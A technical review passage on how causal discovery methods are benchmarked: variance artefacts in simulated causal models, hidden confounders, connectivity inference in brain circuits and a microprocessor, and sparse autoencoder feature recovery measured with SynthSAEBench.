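The last row gives no hint of causal direction. Ormaniec and colleagues proved this for linear systems with Gaussian noise of equal variance, as long as at most one path joins any two variables, ignoring arrow directions. Every graph that implies the same independences can then produce the same data with the same coefficients. If the program instead standardises only after generating all the data, knowing that every coefficient has an absolute value above 1 lets you orient nearly all the arrows that independence tests leave undirected.

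In their benchmark, sorting by R² lost its advantage on iSCM data. AVICI, a neural network pretrained on simulated systems, also lost its advantage, which suggests that it had learned the same pattern. NOTEARS did better than it had on data standardised afterwards. This may be because standardising afterwards raises the noise ratio, which Yi and colleagues linked to NOTEARS's errors, and raises it further as the chain gets longer (see the last column of the table). Losing the clue in the variances therefore does not fully explain why NOTEARS does so badly on standardised data.

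In *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025) set requirements for a realistic generator. How many ancestors a variable has in a model is partly the researcher's choice. Leaving X1 out of the chain removes an ancestor of X2, but X2 still has a variance of 2, so variance shouldn't depend on position in the graph. They want every variable to have mean 0 and variance 1, and the distribution of coefficients and noise to depend only on how many direct causes a variable has, apart from a common rescaling. They also want a cause to be able to have a far larger or far smaller effect than the noise.

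For a variable with d direct causes, their program works as follows:

1. Draw d coefficients from a normal distribution and rescale them so that their squares sum to r², where r is the d-th root of a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Set the noise variance to 1 − r².
3. Calculate the variable's total variance, including any correlation between its causes, and rescale the coefficients and noise to make it 1.

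When a variable has one cause, the coefficient is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so the cause can explain any share of the variance. In an iSCM with unit noise and the usual coefficients, a single cause always explains between 20% and 80% of the variance. A wider range of coefficients would loosen that limit, so it isn't a flaw in internal standardisation itself.

Herman and colleagues compared algorithms on 100 systems of ten variables from each generator. NOTEARS was the best on ordinary simulated data, but its score dropped sharply under every repair. BOSS, which searches over orderings of the variables, was the best on data without a variance pattern. It did notably worse on Herman and colleagues' own data than on iSCM data, even though the two have similar sorting patterns, so something else about the generators must affect its score, perhaps the limit on how strong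 a cause can be.

Their data still has a mild R² pattern, but in the opposite direction, and they argue that real systems should have it too. A regression can reconstruct a cause very accurately from many effects because the effects' separate noise terms average out, but when it predicts an effect from its causes, the effect's own noise limits its accuracy.

Kugler and colleagues object that removing one pattern introduces another. Internal standardisation confines the coefficients to a smaller region, closer to systems in which effects along different causal paths cancel out, so it may make methods that rely on faithfulness perform worse. They conjecture that benchmark designers can only replace one such artefact with another, not eliminate them altogether.

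### Generators that control where hidden causes sit

Simulated confounding also has hidden restrictions. Many generators correlate the noise terms of two variables instead of simulating a hidden variable. To keep the noise covariance matrix valid, a common recipe sets each noise variance to 1 plus the sum of the absolute values of its covariances with the other noise terms. Sun, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing pitfalls in implicit unobserved confounding synthesis*, show that this rules out many systems. For example, if ten variables share one hidden cause equally, the recipe keeps the correlation between any two noise terms below 1/9, however strong the cause is meant to be.

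Some generators also add confounding only between variables that have no direct or indirect effect on each other. They never produce a case in which X affects Y and a hidden U affects both, as happens when an unrecorded attention head feeds two connected heads. In others, hidden variables have no causes of their own, though an unrecorded head in layer 2 can depend on a recorded one in layer 1.

Sun and colleagues generate the hidden variables explicitly. Their program draws a graph of blocks, fills each block with a small causal graph, and connects variables across blocks without creating loops. It then adds arrows until there are enough common causes, generates the data, and deletes the columns for the common causes that the user wants to hide. They prove that this method can produce every system the correlated-noise recipe can, as well as others that it can't.

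To score methods, the program also converts the true graph into one over the remaining variables. If X affects Y and the two also share a hidden cause, the converted graph contains only X→Y, so a score based on it can't show whether a method detected the confounding.

### The dispute over synthetic tests

These flaws support a broader complaint about synthetic tests. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Position: Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption* before defending such tests. Researchers usually design simulations to evaluate their own methods, and their choices can unintentionally favour those methods. The mechanisms are often too simple, and the data often meet every assumption of the method under test. A simulation also can't include complications that nobody thought of.

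Poinsot and colleagues nevertheless argue that synthetic tests are indispensable, because only a simulation gives the true answer to every causal question and lets a researcher change one property at a time. A simulator fitted to real data can be wrong too. They tested RealCause, a popular tool of this kind, on a benchmark for estimating the average effect of a treatment. The tool's original evaluation had reported an error of 0.17 where the true effect was 4.02. Across 100 versions of the dataset, the error averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45, and the ranking of methods changed from one version to another.

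They propose fixing this by stating which causal models, questions and data a test covers, how the program generates them, and how often each kind occurs. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) implements this approach in software. A user specifies a "Space of Interest", which includes the number of variables, the density of arrows, the share of hidden variables and the type of mechanism. The program then samples systems and data from that space and estimates the true answers by intervening in the simulated systems.

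CausalProfiler is proven to give every dataset in the space some chance of appearing when the variables are discrete and the mechanisms are sufficiently flexible. But that chance can be tiny, so an average score still depends on which systems the program samples most often. The version that Panayiotou and colleagues describe also generates only observational data, so it is unsuitable for testing methods that learn from interventions.

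*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests methods on 1,000 synthetic systems, 100 systems modelled on real-world processes, 100 built from scientific formulas, and some real datasets. No method was best on all of them, and success on the synthetic systems did not reliably carry over to the others. This is good evidence against choosing a method by its score on a single generator.

Pretrained methods such as CauScale and FoundCause pose another problem because their training simulations may resemble the test. Any public benchmark can also end up in the training data of later models. Li and colleagues therefore released only half of their generated systems and are holding back the rest for later rounds.

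Kugler and colleagues, who include Weichwald from the 2021 study, question whether sortability is an artefact. If variances in a field do follow the causal order, sorting by variance is a legitimate method that relies on an assumption, just as PC relies on faithfulness. They don't claim that variances generally follow the causal order. They want researchers to defend such assumptions openly, weaken them step by step in benchmarks, and report where each method fails. This seems more useful than looking for a neutral generator. The 2021 result still matters, though, because nobody had presented NOTEARS as a method that depends on the units of measurement.

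### Whether activations leak their order

The chain at the start of this section closely resembles a transformer's residual stream. If each layer's output were independent of the running total, the total's variance would grow with depth, and sorting by variance would recover the order of the layers. In a real network the outputs depend on the total and can partly cancel it, so the pattern might be weaker or absent. None of the sorting studies above measured this pattern in a neural network. Ormaniec and colleagues come closest, noting that their method resembles batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside a network during training.

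A leak would do little harm when a method is given the order of the layers. It matters more for graphs over features in a single layer, such as the one that Meherab and colleagues inferred from GPT-2. Their fit also minimises squared error, so it tends to draw arrows from features with smaller activations to features with larger ones, even though features in the same layer cannot cause one another. Scale can also affect which arrows remain, because a penalty on the size of coefficients favours arrows from features with large activations, which need only small coefficients.

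Both effects are easy to test. A researcher could hide the layer labels, sort the activations once by variance and once by R², and check how well each sort recovers the order of the layers. To test an inferred graph, they could rescale every recorded activation to unit variance and refit the graph. Any arrow that reverses or disappears depended on the original scale.

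## Feedback and unrecorded neurons: simulated brain circuits and a microprocessor

Brain circuits are full of loops, so two neurons can each be a cause of the other, and a method can't sort them into a causal order. Most recordings also capture only a tiny share of the neurons involved. Neuroscientists have tried to infer wiring from activity since at least the 1960s. They have tested their methods on simulated networks, a crab circuit and a computer chip, all of which have known wiring.

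### How loops make unconnected neurons look connected

Suppose each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the other neurons' activity plus an input of its own:

x = Bx + e

Here x lists the activities, B holds the connection strengths, and e lists the independent inputs. If the inputs stay fixed while the network settles, its equilibrium is

x = (I − B)⁻¹e = (I + B + B² + B³ + …)e

B contains the direct effects, B² contains the effects through one intermediate neuron, and so on. The series stops after the longest route unless the circuit has loops, which keep signals circulating and make the series infinite. *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (Wakhloo and Mizera, 2026) uses the same expansion to trace how unconnected neurons become correlated.

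Take three neurons, P, Q and R. P and Q excite each other with strength b, and so do Q and R, but no connection joins P and R. With inputs of variance 1 and unlimited data, the equilibrium gives these values:

| b | Correlation of P and Q (connected) | Correlation of P and R (unconnected) | Regression weight, Q→P (truth: b) | Regression weight, R→P (truth: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.38 | −0.04 |
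| 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.69 | −0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 | −0.26 |

As the connections get stronger, the unconnected pair becomes almost as correlated as the connected one. At b = 0.6 the two correlations differ by only 0.05, so a small error in the inference model can outweigh the difference.

The last two columns come from regressing P on Q and R. As in the introduction's two-variable loop, ignoring the feedback exaggerates the real connection. Here it also adds a false inhibitory connection that grows with b.

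A method with the right model would avoid both errors. In this example, the inverse of the covariance matrix is (I − B)², and its square root is I − B, which has a zero between P and R. This works because each connection is equally strong in both directions and all inputs have the same variance. *Scalability of Asynchronous Networks Is Limited by One-to-One Mapping* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion for a broader class of networks. If the theory's assumptions hold, only one set of effective connections fits the correlations, with a few exceptions.

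Real circuits won't exactly match the model used to infer their connections. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, show that even sophisticated methods with unlimited data from every neuron tend to infer connections between neurons that are highly correlated but unconnected. These correlations arise through indirect routes, but a mismatched model can't fully account for them that way and adds false connections to account for the rest. Das and Fiete therefore urge special caution with strongly connected networks.

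*Differential Covariance* (2017) describes a simulated circuit in which neighbouring neurons received input from the same neuron but had no connection to each other. Plain correlation produced false links between these neighbours. So did the inverse covariance matrix, which is supposed to remove the influence of other recorded neurons, and a version with an extra term for hidden causes.

### Recording before the indirect effects arrive

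Das and Fiete suggest pushing the circuit far from equilibrium with a simple suppressive signal. According to Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling*, researchers would record shortly afterward, without needing to stimulate neurons in detailed individual patterns.

The three-neuron example shows why this could work. Suppose the suppression silences all three neurons, and the network then updates in steps:

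x(1) = e
x(2) = e + Be

At step 2, P's activity is e_P + b·e_Q, which does not depend on R. The activities at step 1 are still independent of one another, so explaining away does not occur. A plain correlation between one neuron at step 1 and another at step 2 is nonzero for the connected pairs and zero for P and R. Das and Fiete write only that the remedy might reduce the bias.

Wakhloo and Mizera use the same head start in ordinary recordings, without any push. Direct connections produce fast peaks in the correlation between two neurons, and longer routes produce slower ones. At high frequencies, the correlation between neurons i and j is therefore approximately

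C_ij ≈ V_ij C_jj + C_ii V_ji*

V_ij is the effective connection from j to i, C_ii and C_jj describe each neuron's own activity, and the star marks a complex conjugate, which reverses time. Because signals take time to travel, the two terms fall on opposite sides of zero delay, so the method can distinguish the connection from j to i from the one from i to j. The formula includes no neurons other than i and j.

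They tested this on a simulated network of 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory spiking neurons, in which each possible connection existed with probability 0.1. They inferred connection strengths from 5.6 hours of activity in only 200 of the neurons. The correlation between inferred and true strengths was 0.86 for excitatory connections and 0.99 for inhibitory connections, which were about four times as strong as the excitatory ones.

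This is consistent with Das and Fiete's warning, which is about highly correlated neurons. Wakhloo and Mizera assume a steady state in which neurons fire asynchronously, so the correlation between any two neurons is small in a large network. Their theory excludes periods when the whole population's activity rises and falls together.

### When most of the neurons go unrecorded

Mehler and Kording (2018), in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, argue that hidden neurons usually make causal inference from brain recordings impossible. They write the activity of all N neurons as

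x_t = A x_(t−1) + noise

and the K recorded signals as y_t = M x_t, where M picks out or averages neurons. The correlation between the signals at one step and the step before is then

R = M A V Mᵀ

where V is the covariance matrix of all the neurons. Connections between unrecorded neurons affect V, and so can change R even if they involve neither of the recorded signals. R has K² entries and A has N², which leaves N² − K² dimensions of wiring that fit equally well. For two signals from 1,000 neurons, that is four measurements for a million unknown strengths.

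Their own simulation used plain correlations to estimate the connections in networks of various sizes, and the estimates got rapidly worse as the networks grew. This tests the effect of network size, which is a separate problem from hidden neurons. For the latter, they cite another simulation study, in which leaving out 20% of the neurons cut reconstruction quality from 100% to 70%, where chance was 50%. Typical recordings of spiking neurons miss nearly all the neurons.

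But the share of missing neurons can't be the only factor, because Wakhloo and Mizera succeeded with 80% missing. *Inferring and validating mechanistic models of neural microcircuits based on spike-train data* (2019) used only 20 of 1,000 simulated neurons. All three methods it compared did well when the connection probability was 0.1. The task became harder at 0.3, when the recorded neurons shared more of their unrecorded inputs.

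With enough data, the method in *Learning neural connectivity from firing activity* (Karbasi, Salavati and Vetterli, 2018) identifies whether each connection is excitatory or inhibitory despite hidden neurons, if those neurons fire independently of one another, their connection strengths average zero, and their activity at distant times is uncorrelated. Karbasi et al. call independence probably the strictest condition. Recurrent networks will often violate it because their hidden neurons also drive one another.

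If the conditions fail, very different circuits can produce the same recording. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (2018) describes two small circuits that differ in crucial ways but have nearly identical measured interactions.

Adding a hidden variable to the model doesn't necessarily solve this. Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, model a neuron's activity as

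y = a·(other neurons) + b·(stimulus) + l·(hidden activity) + noise

When hidden activity makes neurons rise and fall together, the fit can assign that shared variation to the coupling weights a instead of to l. It then overestimates the coupling and underestimates the response to the stimulus. In simulations with known weights, neither the hidden term nor a preference for few connections was enough to remove this error, but accurately choosing which weights are nonzero before estimating their sizes did remove it. In recordings from visual and auditory cortex and the hippocampus, common methods typically overestimated the coupling between neurons.

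Another remedy is to record different neurons in turn. *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data* (2015) simulated a network of 50 neurons and observed only two at each time step. After 5.5 hours of activity, the inferred weights had a correlation of about 0.84 with the true ones, and only 4 of the 448 nonzero weights had the wrong sign. The simulated neurons followed the type of model the method assumes, so this result doesn't address Das and Fiete's mismatch problem. The approach might still suit language models, where storing every activation at once is often impractical but recording a different subset on each run is easy.

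### Granger causality and the rhythm of a crab's stomach

*Granger causality* is a common way to infer the direction of influence from time series. It compares two predictions of Y, one from Y's past alone and one from the past of both X and Y. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first prediction's error to the second's, so zero means X's past does not improve the prediction.

The name is misleading, because prediction doesn't require causation. Suppose a hidden neuron H, whose activity is fresh noise at every step, reaches P after one step and R after two:

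P(t) = H(t − 1) + e1(t)
R(t) = H(t − 2) + e2(t)

R has a variance of 2, and its own past doesn't help to predict it. Adding P's previous value as a predictor reduces the error variance to 1.5, which gives a Granger score of log(2/1.5) = 0.29. The result is a one-way link from P to R, although neither affects the other.

*Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* (Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder, 2011) tested Granger causality on a real circuit with known wiring, the pyloric network of the crab *Cancer borealis*, which drives part of the animal's stomach. Three types of neuron in the network, PD, LP and PY, fire repeatedly in that order. PD and LP inhibit each other, as do LP and PY. PD also inhibits PY, but PY has no connection back to PD.

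In recordings from four crabs, Granger causality returned the same loop every time: PD→LP, LP→PY and PY→PD. The first two connections are real, but PY→PD is not, and the loop leaves out three of the five real connections.

Kispersky and colleagues attribute the false link from PY to PD to the circuit's rhythm. PD is one of the cells that set the pace, so it fires at a predictable delay after PY, and PY's past activity helps predict PD's without influencing it. To check this, they simulated three neurons with the same wiring but made them fire irregularly. The false link was no longer significant (p = 0.33). Four of the five real connections were significant, and the fifth narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.06).

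They also simulated 84 versions of the circuit with a pacemaker. No connection's strength explained more than 5% of the variation in the score. They attribute this to Granger causality combining the strength of a connection with the receiving neuron's own tendency to respond. The false PY→PD link scored 0.22 on average in the versions with a normal rhythm and 0.15 in the others. The reported significance of that difference is probably overstated, since the 84 versions are 12 networks, each simulated at seven temperatures.

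*Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, a commentary on this work by Srinivasan and Stevens (2011), argues that circuits have to keep working when parts of them fail, so the overall pattern doesn't depend on any single connection. Srinivasan and Stevens therefore expect Granger causality to find false connections in all such circuits, and to do worse in vertebrates, which rely on redundant neurons. They may be right, but the crab study supports only a narrower claim, because its simulations varied how regularly the neurons fired and never varied redundancy on its own.

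Feedback creates a further problem, even in simulations with known connections. *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate* (2026) simulated two brain regions that inhibit each other and gradually strengthened one of the connections. The Granger score for that connection rose, but the score for the other fell even though its strength hadn't changed. A researcher comparing the scores before and after could wrongly conclude that both connections had changed.

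Better statistics fix some of Granger causality's problems. Critics had pointed out that a single "state-space" model avoids the bias and variance of an older way of computing the scores. *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al* (2017) accepts this but argues that the resulting "information flow" is still hard to interpret, especially in systems with strong oscillations. This fits the crab results.

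### A microprocessor as a model brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Other researchers had photographed the 6502's circuitry and built a simulator that reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to start three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a "behaviour".

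| Method | What it found | What is known about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, and the rest stopped only some games | Transistors carry out simple functions and aren't specific to a game |
| Measuring responses to screen brightness | A few transistors "tuned" to the brightness of the latest pixel | None of the five examples is directly related to brightness |
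| Averaging activity within regions | Brain-like rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality between regions | Some real links, a false one and a missing one | See below |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that match the clock and the read/write signal | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

The Granger analysis used activity averaged over five regions: two parts of the decoder (which interprets instructions), the status bits, the registers and the accumulator. The method correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits and the registers affect the accumulator. During Donkey Kong, it also found communication between the two parts of the decoder, which actually work independently. During Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

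Averaging over a region may have hidden the relevant signals. The chip is also deterministic, so its regions, like a language model's activations, lack the independent noise that Granger causality and most causal discovery methods rely on.

The removal experiment had a different problem. Its causal finding is correct, since some transistors are necessary for one game and not for the other two, but it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor" when it might be part of a circuit that adds numbers. An interpretability researcher could make the same mistake after removing an attention head and seeing only one task fail. Jonas and Kording suggest that removal would be more informative if the chip repeated a single operation, such as the same sum, so that researchers could isolate one function.

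The microprocessor study acknowledges several limits. A brain is noisier, far more parallel and built from many kinds of cell, so results from a chip may not carry over. The study covered only the start of three games and used mostly classic methods. Its standard was also very demanding, because the results had to lead someone to the explanation that an engineering student learns. A method could recover a correct causal graph and still fail that test, so the study is better evidence about the gap between a causal graph and an explanation than about how often causal discovery infers wrong edges.

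### Methods that allow loops

Some causal discovery methods allow cycles in the causal graph. Mooij and Heskes (2013), in *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data*, start from the equilibrium relation above, but let the effects be nonlinear and approximate them with a separate linear model for each experimental condition. They still assume that the system has settled, that there are no hidden confounders, and that each set of inputs leads to exactly one equilibrium.

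The main mathematical change when loops are allowed is a factor of |det(I − B)| in the probability of the data. Without loops this determinant is 1, so a program can fit each variable separately. With loops, the determinant depends on all the connection strengths in a cycle, so the program has to fit them jointly. Loops also make the search much larger, increasing the number of possible graphs for eleven variables from about 3 × 10²² to about 10³³.

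Interventions help because recordings alone often can't determine the strengths. In the two-variable loop from the introduction, Gaussian data supply two variances and one covariance. If the noise variances are unknown, a method has to find four unknowns from those three numbers.

Mooij and Heskes applied their method to the 11 signalling molecules from the last section, using data from eight experimental conditions. They found evidence for three loops, each between two molecules. One reason to expect feedback is that a drug that inhibits Mek also changes the amount of Raf, which experts place upstream of Mek. But Mooij and Heskes note that the drug might act on more than one molecule. Nobody knows for certain which loops exist in these cells.

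Allowing loops lowered the fit score (lower is better) from 83,700 to 80,400 with linear effects, but only from 77,700 to 76,600 with nonlinear ones. Some of the apparent evidence for feedback in the linear model may therefore come from nonlinear effects. The set of arrows was fairly stable, but the data often couldn't determine their strengths, so predictions about the size of an intervention's effect would be unreliable.

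One version of the method was biased toward finding loops that didn't exist, because it let every variable downstream of an intervention have new parameters. In a single large loop, every variable is downstream of every other, so the model could fit each condition almost separately. Mooij and Heskes replaced that version with one that discourages parameter changes.

*Causality as a Minimum Energy Principle* (Chung, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on simulated time series from six variables, four of which form a known loop, 1→2→3→4→1. The method starts from delayed correlations, treats them as flows along the arrows, and keeps only the part that circulates without building up anywhere. The table gives the similarity between the inferred and true flows around the loop at a medium noise level. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match.

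| Method | Strong circulation | Weak circulation |
|---|---|---|
| Granger causality | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Nonlinear regression | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Delayed correlation | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Circulating flow (new method) | 0.96 | 0.65 |

The comparison favours the new method because it returns only circulating flows and was tested on a system built around one ring. The score also ignores false arrows outside the ring. Chung and colleagues report no control test on a system without a loop, which would show how often the method finds circulation that isn't there. When circulation is weak, the new method's advantage over delayed correlation is small.

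They also describe Granger causality as largely restricted to acyclic systems, which isn't quite right. Kispersky and colleagues used it to recover a ring of three simulated neurons, each inhibiting the next, when the neurons fired irregularly. Granger causality can represent delayed feedback because each variable's past can help predict the others. Its low score here may be due more to the short series, which had only 200 time points for six variables and effects spread over ten lags.

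### Recurrent and looped artificial networks

Wakhloo and Mizera's study is the closest of these to artificial networks. Their theory covers networks of units with smooth activity, a standard form of recurrent network, but they ran their simulated test on spiking neurons.

A recurrent network's causal graph has no cycles if each step has its own variables. The same is true of a *looped transformer*, which sends its activations through the same layers several times. But if a researcher records only the final state, after the network has settled, the activations follow a nonlinear version of the equilibrium relation, and strongly correlated units may not be connected.

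Far-from-equilibrium recording is much easier here than in a brain. A researcher can set the whole state to chosen values, run one step and read the result, without a suppressive signal. Choosing each unit's starting value independently would also remove the correlations that cause the problem, although it might put the network in states it never normally enters.

A direct test would multiply all the known weights of a small recurrent network by a gain, raised from weak recurrence to the point where activity becomes unstable. At each gain, the tester would infer the connections once from settled states and once from the first step after a reset, then count the links inferred between unconnected units. Hiding a growing share of the units would add confounding. A repeating input would show whether regular text, such as a long table, misleads Granger causality as the crab's rhythm did.

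## Synthetic activations with known features

In the brain and microprocessor tests, researchers already knew the variables (neurons, transistors or averages over regions), but in a language model they have to find the variables before they can work out the causal links between them. Raw units often mix several features, and the SAEs meant to separate those features can merge two, split one or miss some. A graph over the wrong variables will be wrong even if the causal discovery method works perfectly.

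### How a layer stores more features than it has dimensions

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines *superposition* as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In the standard model, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and reading one feature also picks up part of the others (*interference*).

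A single number can store two features. Let h = f1 − f2, where f1 and f2 are rarely active and never negative. If only one is active, the sign of h shows which one, and its size shows how strongly it is active. This fails only when both are active. Shi and colleagues note that a readout with negative values set to zero recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

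Overlap also makes interventions less precise, because an intervention on one variable is also a small intervention on many others. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) analyses a model in which adding δ to one feature changes the reading of another by δ times the cosine of the angle between their directions.

### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

In February 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, released a generator that produces activations from known features. The standard version works as follows:

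1. Draw 16,384 random directions of length 1 in 768 dimensions and push them slightly apart. On average, a direction and its closest neighbour have a cosine similarity of about 0.15, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.
2. Choose which features fire, using a *Gaussian copula*. The program draws a correlated set of normally distributed numbers, one per feature, and a feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold. Firing probabilities range from 0.4 to 0.0005, which correspond to thresholds of 0.25 and 3.29.
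3. Give each firing feature a strength, typically between 4 and 5.
4. Apply the hierarchy. It arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, in which each parent has four children. A child such as "golden retriever" can fire only if its parent, "dog", fires, and its strength scales with its parent's. Only one child of a parent can fire at a time. (Step 2 raises the children's probabilities to compensate.)
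5. Multiply each direction by its feature's strength, add the results together, and add a constant vector.

About 34 features are active in each sample. The correlations in step 2 come from 25 shared random numbers that influence every feature by different amounts. At the standard settings these correlations are weak, typically about 0.05, positive or negative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that strengthening the correlations had less effect on the SAEs than increasing superposition did.

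An SAE's learned units are called *latents*, to distinguish them from the true features. Two scores measure how well an SAE recovers the features. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarity between their directions. The *F1 score* treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best, and combines the precision and recall of its firings.

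The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, so at least 12,288 features can't have a latent of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because real SAEs also appear to have fewer latents than the model has features.

### What the SAEs recovered

| SAE design | How it works | Reconstruction of activations | Recovery of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one must each reconstruct the activation | Poor | Best, with F1 up to about 0.88 |
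| BatchTopK | Keeps the strongest latents across a batch of samples | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| JumpReLU | Learns a firing threshold for each latent | Close to BatchTopK | Close to BatchTopK |
| Matching Pursuit | Picks latents one at a time and subtracts each before picking the next | Best | Poor |

For comparison, logistic regressions trained on the true labels detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974. The activations therefore contain enough information to identify these features, but the SAEs extract only part of it.

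Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that SAEs trained on real language models show the same patterns. Matryoshka SAEs detect concepts well but reconstruct poorly, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but detect concepts poorly. Supervised classifiers detect concepts better than SAEs do. Allowing more latents to fire raises recall and lowers precision. The benchmark also revealed a failure that would be hard to see in a real model. As superposition increased, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features less well, which suggests that they were fitting the interference.

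They call the benchmark a lower-bound test because an SAE that fails when every feature really is a direction is unlikely to work on a real model. The benchmark is a reasonable filter, but the argument isn't conclusive. They estimate that the benchmark has more interference than a modern large model would have with trillions of features, so an SAE could fail here because of crowding that a larger model doesn't have.

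An SAE can miss most features even when it has one latent per feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and trained four SAE designs with 3,200 latents each. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on how many latents can fire in each sample.

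### Whether the usual quality scores track recovery

Researchers can't compute MCC or F1 for a real model, so they use indirect scores. In May 2026, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used SynthSAEBench to check three of them:

- *Sparse probing* trains a classifier to detect a concept from only a few latents.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) removes the latents most important for detecting one class, such as a profession, and checks that classifiers for the other classes still work.
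- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on an irrelevant attribute, such as gender. It removes the latents tied to that attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs (five designs at seven sparsity levels) and built synthetic versions of the three tests. The table gives the rank correlation between each indirect score and the measures of true quality, for features common enough that the SAEs should have learned them. A useful score should have a clearly positive correlation with at least one of these measures.

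| Indirect score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP. SCR looks acceptable when it removes 10 latents, the standard setting, but a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the generator.

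Sparse probing did best, although it distinguishes poorly between SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This may help explain why Korznikov and colleagues found that, on real activations, SAEs with partly random, frozen components scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for fully trained ones.

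Sparse probing also ignores the latents' directions. When Chanin shuffled the directions in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, so that each latent fired as before but pointed the wrong way, the score only fell from 0.858 to 0.857. This matters for causal work because an intervention along a latent's direction depends on that direction being right, which MCC measures. Inferring a graph from recordings depends on latents firing at the right times. F1 measures this, but even the most reliable of the three scores predicts F1 only weakly.

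The audit used only three random sets of tasks, and it couldn't test two other common scores on synthetic data because they need real text or a real language model.

### A missed feature becomes a hidden confounder

The two worked examples that follow are new to this report. In the first, feature F in layer 5 fires on 10% of prompts. Feature A in layer 7 and feature B in layer 9 each fire with probability 0.8 when F fires and 0.05 when it doesn't. A and B don't affect each other. The SAEs recover A and B perfectly, but F may have no latent, an imperfect one or a perfect one.

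| Latent for F | Prompts compared | B fires when A fires | B fires when A is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 53% | 7% |
| Catches 80% of F's firings, with no false alarms | Those where the latent is silent | 25% | 5% |
| Perfect | Those where the latent is silent | 5% | 5% |

With no latent for F, A and B look strongly linked. Knowing the order of the layers only ensures that the false arrow points from A to B. An intervention would expose the error, because B fires on 12.5% of prompts whether A is switched on or off.

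The imperfect latent has an F1 of 0.89, about as good as the best average in SynthSAEBench, yet conditioning on it removes only part of the false link. This is a form of measurement error. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2017) shows that noise in the measurements changes which variables are conditionally independent, so the inferred graph can differ greatly from the true one. In an example from *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018), a test stopped detecting a true conditional independence once error made up more than about a quarter of a variable's measured variance.

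SAEs mostly miss rare features, which do less damage than common ones. The correlation between A and B is 0.46 if F fires on 10% of prompts, but only 0.01 if it fires on 0.1%. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, however, the three weaker designs probably missed features that fired on up to about 3% of samples, and at that rate the correlation would still be 0.24.

### A split feature hides its own effect

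In the second example, an SAE splits a feature F into two latents, P and Q, that add up to F:

P = 0.5F + 0.02e1
Q = 0.5F − 0.02e1
Z = P + Q + e2

F has variance 1, and Z is a feature in a later layer. P and Q both affect Z with strength 1, and each has a correlation of 0.71 with it. But P and Q have a correlation of 0.997 with each other, so the partial correlation between P and Z given Q is only 0.04, which is too weak for a standard test to detect reliably with 1,000 samples.

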